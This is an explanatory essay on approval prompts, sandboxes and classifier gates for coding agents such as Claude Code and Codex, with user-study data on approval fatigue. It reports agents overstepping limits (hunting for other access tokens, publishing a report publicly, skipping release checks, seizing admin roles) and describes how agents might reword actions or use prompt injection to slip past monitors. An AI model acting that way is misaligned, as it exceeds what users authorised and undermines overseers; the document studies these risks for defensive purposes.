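In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness requires the user's approval for most actions that edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or reach the network. This requirement depends on the type of action and hardly at all on its risk, so a long session can produce hundreds of prompts. People who answer that many tend to stop reading them.

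Standing rules reduce the number of prompts. An allow rule lets a command run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule forces a prompt. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips ordinary prompts. Another mode, meant for automated jobs, blocks every action that would otherwise cause a prompt, so the job never waits for an answer.

How much a rule permits depends on its wording. A rule that allows "npm test" lets the agent run a project's tests, but one that allows any command beginning with "python" lets it do almost anything, because the agent can write the Python program itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with no sandbox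 and no approvals.

Deny rules have the opposite weakness because they match the text of a command. The shop in the sales-report example could forbid "resync", but the agent could still restore the same old backup with the ordinary copy command.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code's plan mode requires the user's approval before the agent starts making changes. The agent reads files, runs commands to investigate and writes a plan, while the harness blocks edits to the source code. The user can then accept the plan, rewrite it in a text editor or ask the agent to keep planning. Accepting the plan ends plan mode, and the user chooses whether to check each edit by hand or leave that to the classifier.

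This arrangement lets the agent explore before it asks. Exploring first helped Claude find missing facts in the tests by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues. Exploring can also do damage, so where auto mode is available, the classifier reviews the shell commands the agent runs while planning.

The user has to judge a plan from the agent's own description, and the plan covers only what the agent expected. If a step fails and the agent improvises, the harness checks each new action under the chosen mode. To approve a new plan as a whole, the user has to switch plan mode on again.

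### Containing trials in a sandbox

Codex relies first on a sandbox that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent can normally read files, and can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, without asking. The sandbox blocks network access, and the agent requests approval when it needs to use the network or edit a file elsewhere. The agent can therefore try ten ways to get a program to compile without interrupting the user.

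The sandbox mode determines whether a command can only read, can also write within the project, or can access everything. The approval policy determines when the agent has to ask. An "on-request" policy has the agent ask before going beyond the sandbox's limits, while "never" requires it to work within them. A "granular" policy keeps some kinds of approval prompt and automatically rejects the rest.

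Unlike a training sandbox, a Codex sandbox holds the user's real files. Its boundary limits where damage can occur but doesn't undo it, so OpenAI relies on version control, software that stores earlier versions of a project, for recovery. Codex recommends write access only if the folder is under version control, and read-only access otherwise. It also makes the project's ".git" folder read-only to protect the stored history. This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's condition that an exploring agent must always have a way back, although nobody computes the probability of return.

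*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI enforces the limits on macOS, Linux and Windows. The company treats the sandbox as one of several layers, with the model's training as the foundation.

Simon Willison's research project at the company Prime Radiant takes enforcement in code further. Its tools, released in *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026), make every command from Claude Code, Codex or a third agent, Pi, run inside a separate Linux system that can access only the folders and internet hosts the user has allowed. The three prototypes, built on WebAssembly, Apple's containers and a Microsoft tool called Quicksand, all use the same protocols. One aim is to make smaller, less capable models safer to use.

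With a sandbox, the overseer decides what the agent can access before the session starts, so no model has to judge a command while the agent waits. A forbidden folder is absent from the agent's environment. The agent can't argue its way past this limit, which holds even for commands nobody anticipated. But the sandbox treats all uses of an allowed folder or host alike. It can't distinguish deleting a temporary file from deleting the only copy of a report, or sending an allowed host a harmless query from sending it a password.

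A sandbox refusal can also look like an ordinary fault to the agent. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, missing files and denied permissions were the errors that led agents to improvise unsafely. An agent may likewise look for a way around the sandbox, so the sandbox has to be secure. By default, Claude Code can retry a failed sandboxed command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission checks. An allow rule can approve that retry without a prompt, and a strict setting disables these retries.

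### Auto mode, step by step

Auto mode replaces most of the user's decisions with those of a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, and the documentation from late November 2026 records several later changes. Each proposed action goes through the following steps:

1. The harness applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. It first sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary programs, such as the one for Python, because they would keep the riskiest commands away from the classifier.
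2. Reading and searching files pass without review, since these tools can't change anything.
3. Edits inside the project folder also pass, on the grounds that people can inspect and reverse them through version control.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes most shell commands, web requests, file changes outside the project and the start of any helper agent.
5. In its first stage, the classifier gives a one-word verdict, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
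6. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The first stage is fast and uses little compute, but it stops many harmless actions. The second stage allows most of these, but also lets through a few additional dangerous ones.

The free passes have exceptions. Some project files control how later commands behave, such as the settings of the shell, version control and Claude Code itself. An agent could weaken its own permission checks by editing these files, so the harness sends such edits to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. Commands that would delete the user's home directory or the whole disk bypass the classifier, and in a terminal the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, the harness refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered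 prompts, the harness refuses further such deletions immediately.

### What the classifier doesn't get to read

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. The harness removes all of the agent's explanations because Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge only the action. An agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved it an hour ago.

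The harness also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the classifier's input. These results may contain a "prompt injection", text that an attacker has planted to give the agent new instructions. If the agent follows a planted instruction to send the project's passwords to a certain address, the classifier sees the attempt but not the file containing the instruction, and nothing in the user's messages justifies the attempt. A separate program scans the results for such text and warns the agent.

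Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. The classifier performed worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the results, possibly because the agent's framing influenced it. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The information selected for the classifier can leave out facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since supplied some missing facts by other means. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the harness checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. A shield similarly uses the state of the environment as well as the action.

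The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. It also treats chained commands as one action. Otherwise the agent could split a dangerous operation into pieces that each look harmless.

Delegation could open another loophole. When the main agent starts a helper, the helper receives its task as a user message, so anything the main agent asks for looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the helper starts, while it can still see that the agent, not the user, chose it. It then checks each of the helper's actions and reviews the helper's whole record at the end. If it finds a problem in this final review, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a warning attached.

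### What the user has authorised

The most important rule for exploration is that an agent may do what the user asked for but needs the user's approval for anything it chose on its own. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project) doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. "Can we fix this?" is a question and doesn't authorise a fix.

The classifier acts as a gate on strategies that the agent improvises. The agent's actions usually follow from the user's request as long as the expected route works. If that route fails, the agent has to pick another, which the user never mentioned. Even if the agent is right that the new route leads to the goal, the classifier still checks whether the user agreed to it.

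The rule applies only to actions that reach the classifier, and it works together with a list of dangerous categories. The agent can improvise freely in the project's own files, but it faces restrictions when an action would destroy data, send information outside, weaken security or affect other people's work.

Users can widen or narrow the authorisation in conversation. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" is too vague, because a forced push overwrites shared history and the user hasn't named the branch. An approval normally covers only one action. This is stricter than the rule for Kosoy's agent, which needed only one precedent.

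If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. The classifier rereads the restriction in the conversation at each check because the harness doesn't store it as a rule, so the restriction can be lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must not happen.

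Some actions stay blocked even with the user's consent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes sending code or secrets to outsiders among these. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Improvising to finish the job

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it misjudges the effects, an attacker has misled it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The company tuned the classifier mainly for the first two because it had seen both in its own work.

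In one incident, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it began to search the machine's settings and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task. Auto mode is designed to block that search. The agent in Jha and colleagues' experiment did much the same when it couldn't open a protected file, so the behaviour isn't limited to one laboratory or to artificial errors.

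Anthropic describes another case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next. Publishing the report there would have solved the stated problem by letting colleagues open it, but it would also have let everyone else open it.

Several other cases follow the same course:

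- A check before a software release failed, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.
- A user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's.
- A user wanted an account that could only read billing data. Claude reached for a role with full administrative control.

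Each of these agents had a legitimate goal and chose a means whose side effects it had underestimated or ignored. Asking what the user had agreed to exposes the problem in every case, whereas a trigger that looked for malicious intent would have found nothing. Anthropic selected these incidents to illustrate its product, so they show that such improvisation happens in ordinary work but are weak evidence of how often. Some of them also describe what auto mode is meant to block rather than something it actually blocked.

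### After a denial

Auto mode returns a denial to the agent with a reason, and instructs it to find a safer path and not to work around the block. If a denial stopped the agent instead, one false alarm might end a job that had run for hours. The agent that couldn't use other people's tokens might finish the parts of the task that need no login, or ask for the right token.

This fallback gives the agent information about the gate. A well-behaved agent uses it to choose a safer method, but it could also help an agent find a wording that passes. Anthropic therefore limits the number of denials. After 3 in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change these thresholds, which limit how much the agent can explore through refused attempts.

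If each reworded attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the gate, an agent would succeed 14 percent of the time with three attempts and 92 percent of the time with fifty. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that detects one version of an action will probably detect the next. The figures still show why a gate that returns its reasons needs a limit on attempts.

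That limit has become weaker in unattended runs. Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached the limit, since there was nobody to ask. By late November 2026, Anthropic had changed this so that the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can continue to propose alternatives. The change keeps false alarms from ending long jobs, but it also removes the only hard stop on repeated attempts.

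Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. The classifier therefore has to catch some misunderstandings that a question could have prevented. This makes the classifier's task considerably harder, because models in the earlier experiments often went ahead with facts missing.

If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the harness blocks the action. Silence from the overseer therefore never counts as approval.

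### How Codex does it

OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, Auto-review, keeps the sandbox and the approval policy but replaces the person who answers approval requests with a separate reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues favour a separate reviewer because the main agent has been optimised to finish the task, which pushes it towards treating approval requirements as obstacles. In their illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer.

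The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets out its rules, which differ from Anthropic's in several ways:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Most actions other than reading and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary and some uses of outside tools |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included |
| Results of earlier actions | Withheld | Included where relevant |
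| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | The user gets prompts again | The harness interrupts the turn |

The Codex reviewer receives results, so it can check where a job number came from, and it may read further files to find out. But it is also exposed to the agent's account of events and to any hostile text in those results. Neither company gives its reviewer the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company says it does not guarantee security.

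The reviewer weighs risk against authorisation. Low- and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always refuses critical-risk actions. After a denial, OpenAI's harness tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by indirect means. The agent must choose a substantially safer action or stop and ask. The harness treats a denial differently from an ordinary sandbox error, so the agent is less likely to mistake one for the other.

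The two limits on denials suit different patterns of behaviour. An agent under Auto-review could receive nine denials in every fifty reviews without triggering the limit, as long as there were never three in a row. Over 500 reviews in one turn, it could receive 90 denials, while Claude Code would have paused at the twentieth. Codex users can overrule a denial for one retry of the exact same action. The reviewer still examines the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

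### The defaults in late 2026

Most users keep the settings they start with, so the default largely determines who oversees the agent. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. In recent versions, it is the default on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for the US health-privacy law HIPAA still start in Manual mode. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode, and the harness blocks anything that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it beforehand.

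On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three subscriptions. This extends the classifier beyond programming, to people who may be unfamiliar with shell commands. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In a project under version control, Codex by default lets the agent work freely in the sandbox and asks the user to approve requests to leave it, unless the user or an administrator turns on Auto-review. In August 2026 OpenAI removed an older policy called "untrusted", which ran commands from a list of known safe ones and prompted for anything that could change data. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, notes that it has no direct successor for projects in which the agent may write. The remaining "on-request" policy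 lets commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt, so users who want prompts for particular commands have to write separate rules.

### Danger and novelty

Permission systems mostly base approval on how much harm an action could do and whether the user wanted it. They rarely measure how well the agent can predict the action's consequences. An agent may try a programming technique it has never used before, as long as it stays inside the project. But it needs approval for every force push, even if it has done many before and can predict the result well.

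Given the problems with using unfamiliarity as a trigger, it is sensible to base approval on danger. Approval can then be required mainly for the few actions that would be hard to reverse.

A few approval triggers respond to something new. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's internal deployment requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar internet domain. Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent reads a file outside the project, and one answer can apply permanently. In both cases the harness checks whether a location is on a list, not whether the agent understands what it is doing there.

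One of Claude Code's rules comes closer to addressing uncertainty about consequences. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the classifier can't tell from the conversation what the variable contains, the classifier blocks the command. The agent can clear the block by writing out the actual path, so it has to find out what the command would delete before running it.

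No such rule would help with "resync". Because it is a shell command, the classifier would receive it along with the user's request for a sales report. Without information that the command restores an old backup, the classifier would have only the name to go on, like the deputy who had never heard of it. It might block the command because the user never mentioned changing a shared database, or allow it because refreshing a table seems like part of preparing the report. If the database were on another machine, a sandbox without network access would stop the command whether or not anyone understood it. A trigger based on novelty would also stop it, and would send it to the administrator along with every other command the agent had never used.

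## How reliably people and classifiers judge requests

Sending "resync" to the database administrator doesn't help if the administrator approves it without reading it. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how often people do this and whether its classifier does better. Independent researchers have run smaller experiments on the same problem.

### One dangerous command among many

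A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for the study Anthropic published in August 2026. The testers worked in a test environment and believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

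Anthropic reports that 143 testers refused the command, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Broken down by both decisions, the results were:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to judge too, so an ordinary user can't be relied on to catch them.

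Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the decline may be due to a change in which testers were being measured, because those who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers had no stake in the outcome. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, although people who know that someone is evaluating them may also be more careful than usual. The swapped command probably had little to do with the tester's task, which would help a classifier that compares each action with what the user asked for. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. These problems can't easily explain the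 whole gap between 13.6 and 89 percent, but neither figure is a reliable estimate for ordinary work.

### When bad requests are common

People caught far more in two independent experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach.

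For a second group of users, a model allowed some actions itself and sent the rest to the user for approval. It sent users all seven overreaching actions, but they still approved them 46 percent of the time.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about.

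Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, though nobody had requested it. But participants also sometimes contradicted their earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, they had judged examples of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" was later prompted about that action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it, though no real money or data was at stake.

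The other experiment examined what a prompt needs to show. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them violations. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts:

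| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts better may have helped further, but the difference between the last two groups is small and could be chance. People in both groups approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps, so neither format helped more with those.

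Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short version. An overseer has time for that only if the trigger sends few requests.

These volunteer reviewers blocked between 45 and 76 percent of the bad requests, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. The frequency of bad requests probably explains much of the difference. Someone who finds a problem in every second request keeps looking for the next one, whereas Anthropic's testers had seen only ordinary prompts before the dangerous one. The volunteers also had nothing to do except judge requests, so their results show what people can catch when they concentrate. A developer in the middle of a project is more like Anthropic's testers.

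Even an attentive person can misjudge a request when the prompt leaves out the important fact. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

### Why people reject plans more often

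Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figures, and 97 percent according to its August figures. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of prompts if 99 percent were harmless. The rate is worrying because the experiment suggests that people also approve most of the dangerous ones.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of them.

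Developers' accounts of their own habits fit this contrast. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of working faster. Because these are self-reports, they may overstate how careful people are.

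Developers see plans less often than prompts, and plans cover matters they already have opinions about. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrate their supervision in the planning stage to reduce the work later. Some have several agents draft plans and use the disagreements to find weak assumptions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar accounts from interviews with 17 experienced developers. One developer described asking an agent why it needed two classes in its design.

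This is a reason to ask for approval of a strategy rather than of each command. A decision about strategy can also cover more. If the user refuses "resync", the agent can still use the copy command, but rejecting any plan that changes the shared sales table rules out both. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach, because the agent can't tell from a simple "no" which one the user meant.

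But the 39 percent rejection rate doesn't show that people catch more danger in plans. They may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, leaves out a feature or needs another draft. If one plan in a hundred contained a dangerous step, at most one in 39 rejections would be for that reason, and the rejection rate could still be 39 percent if users caught none of those steps.

A plan can also leave out the dangerous part. "Refresh the sales table" sounds sensible but doesn't mention that the agent will do it by restoring last night's backup. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did, and rarely watched the agent work. Careful review of the plan may therefore make people less careful about what follows. To find out whether plan review works better, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic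 did with prompts, and count how many people notice, which none of these studies did.

### Consent to something else

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors in March 2026 on three sets of actions. The first set contained harmless actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained artificial attempts to send confidential data outside.

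| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed a real overreaching action (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowed an artificial data leak (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but more than doubles the share of real overreach that gets through. The 17 percent is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The set doesn't include overreach that nobody noticed, and a classifier may miss more of it.

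In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier would treat this as permission for a forced push. In other cases, it counted the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions to prevent such mistakes, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

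This is a serious weakness in a gate for exploration, because an agent's improvised action is nearly always related to something the user wanted, so some statement usually looks like consent. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, because most of its testers weren't careful reviewers.

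Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about selected customers, reports that the classifier denied at least one action in about 10 percent of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one denial, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the denials were useful blocks or false alarms. One Gusto engineer still approves each action by hand when the work affects live systems.

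Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent, and it also got better at catching attacks that Anthropic had never seen. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

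Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested complete agents against prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. But with all permission checks switched off, only 0.09 percent succeeded against the Claude models. The Claude models' own resistance therefore accounts for nearly all of their auto mode result, which is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

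Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the August study. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection, since Anthropic had commissioned that evaluation.

### Harm in real sessions

To learn how much harm occurs in practice, which tests with planted commands can't establish, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 for severity.

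Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison includes only flagged sessions, so it depends on how often the safety system flags manual and auto mode sessions. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of each kind, and six in each group contain serious harm. If the system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3 percent for manual and 2.4 percent for auto mode, although both modes are equally safe. Anthropic's figures don't rule this out, and something like it could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and contain more minor things to flag.

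Users also choose their mode. The Gusto engineer reserves manual approval for live systems, where a mistake does more damage than in a test project. If other users do the same, that alone would make manual sessions look worse. Some sessions counted as manual may also have had broad allow rules, so nobody saw the harmful command before it ran. Anthropic could have avoided these problems by assigning users to the two modes at random and counting harm in all their sessions. The comparison is compatible with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

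### How oversight wears down the overseer

The decline from 17 to 5 percent happened within single sessions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also makes people worse at it over months and years, and that the way companies design agents contributes to this.

One argument is that users have two roles. They want to finish a task, but they also have to judge every step the agent takes towards it, with more text to read than anyone can follow. Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. Over time, people who leave the work to an agent get less practice and lose the skill they need to notice the agent's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this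 in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases in which it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the decline. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, a model may learn to write that way. This would be reward hacking of the overseer, as when a model wins approval in training with a persuasive but false explanation. They present this as a risk, not as something anyone has observed.

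The evidence for fatigue and misplaced trust is fairly good. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the automatic checks provided, though the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they fixed the defect. This experiment tested the review of finished work, not approval beforehand, but it shows that an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the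 review.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 experiment, participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an agent that uses websites through the screen as a person does. According to Hossain and colleagues, such oversight helps people avoid manipulative web pages but also narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

There is less evidence that using agents erodes skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research on other kinds of automation, and on early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity. Neither measures whether people who approve an agent's actions get worse at it over the years. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, though these groups had only seven and six people. People who often used agents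 did no worse than people who seldom did. This suggests no rapid decline in skill, but a single experiment with 36 people can't rule out a slow one.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could:

- ask users to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- group related actions into one review, and have programs check whatever needs no human judgement;
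- ask a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption the approval rests on.

Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding people for volume alone. They could also make sure reviewers don't personally benefit from approving a request.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether the reviewer notices them. Anthropic's experiment did this once per session, as a measurement. If employers did it regularly, bad requests would be less rare, which might keep reviewers alert. Reviewers would also learn which planted errors they had missed, which they can't tell from how confident they feel. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the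 second. Every participant saw the results, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people won't get used to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, whereas a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate. They also argue that better explanations won't be enough, because a tired reviewer doesn't read them. But they concede that users may dislike systems that slow them down. Planting errors and timing reviews is also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of protecting them from fatigue.

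## Whether approval reduces risk or moves it elsewhere

Even a tireless reviewer can stop only the actions submitted for review. Approval reduces risk if total harm falls while agents get the same amount of useful work done, but it moves the risk elsewhere if the harm instead occurs where the review doesn't cover it, such as in a session with the checks switched off or a job that waits too long for approval.

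Approval's effect on risk has to be judged alongside how much useful work the agent does. An agent that needs approval for everything and rarely gets it does little damage because it does little work. A smoother approval process can lead to more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers deliver about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). If dangerous attempts grow in proportion to the work, the approval process has to let through a fifth fewer of them per task to keep total harm the same.

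A simple formula shows what to look for. If agents attempt $D$ dangerous actions, a share $g$ of them reaches the gate, and the overseer catches a share $c$ of those, the number that goes through is

$$H = D\,(1 - g\,c)$$

With 1,000 dangerous actions and the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, this gives:

| Overseer | All actions reach the gate | A quarter go around it |
|---|---|---|
| People, who catch 13.6% | 864 | 898 |
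| Classifier, which catches 89% | 110 | 333 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the catch rates come from planted commands and nobody has measured what share of dangerous actions avoids review. Still, the table shows that a way around the gate matters more as the overseer gets better. The bypass adds only 34 harmful actions when people review and approve nearly everything, but it triples the number when the classifier reviews. Only the product of $g$ and $c$ matters, so a strict gate that catches 90 percent of the dangerous actions it reviews but leads half of them to bypass it stops fewer than a milder gate that catches 60 percent and that everybody leaves on.

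The formula treats $D$ as fixed, but a gate can change how many dangerous actions agents attempt. It also treats every dangerous action as equally bad, though a few of them may do most of the damage.

### Checks that users switch off

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code in the terminal had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic. Nearly all of them had written a broad one. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had at some point used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

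A quarter of sessions doesn't necessarily account for a quarter of the risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent of the practitioners who answered the permission questions said they were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment. If people mostly switch off the checks where nothing valuable can break, little harm results. But they also cut corners under pressure. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described generating it without reading anything.

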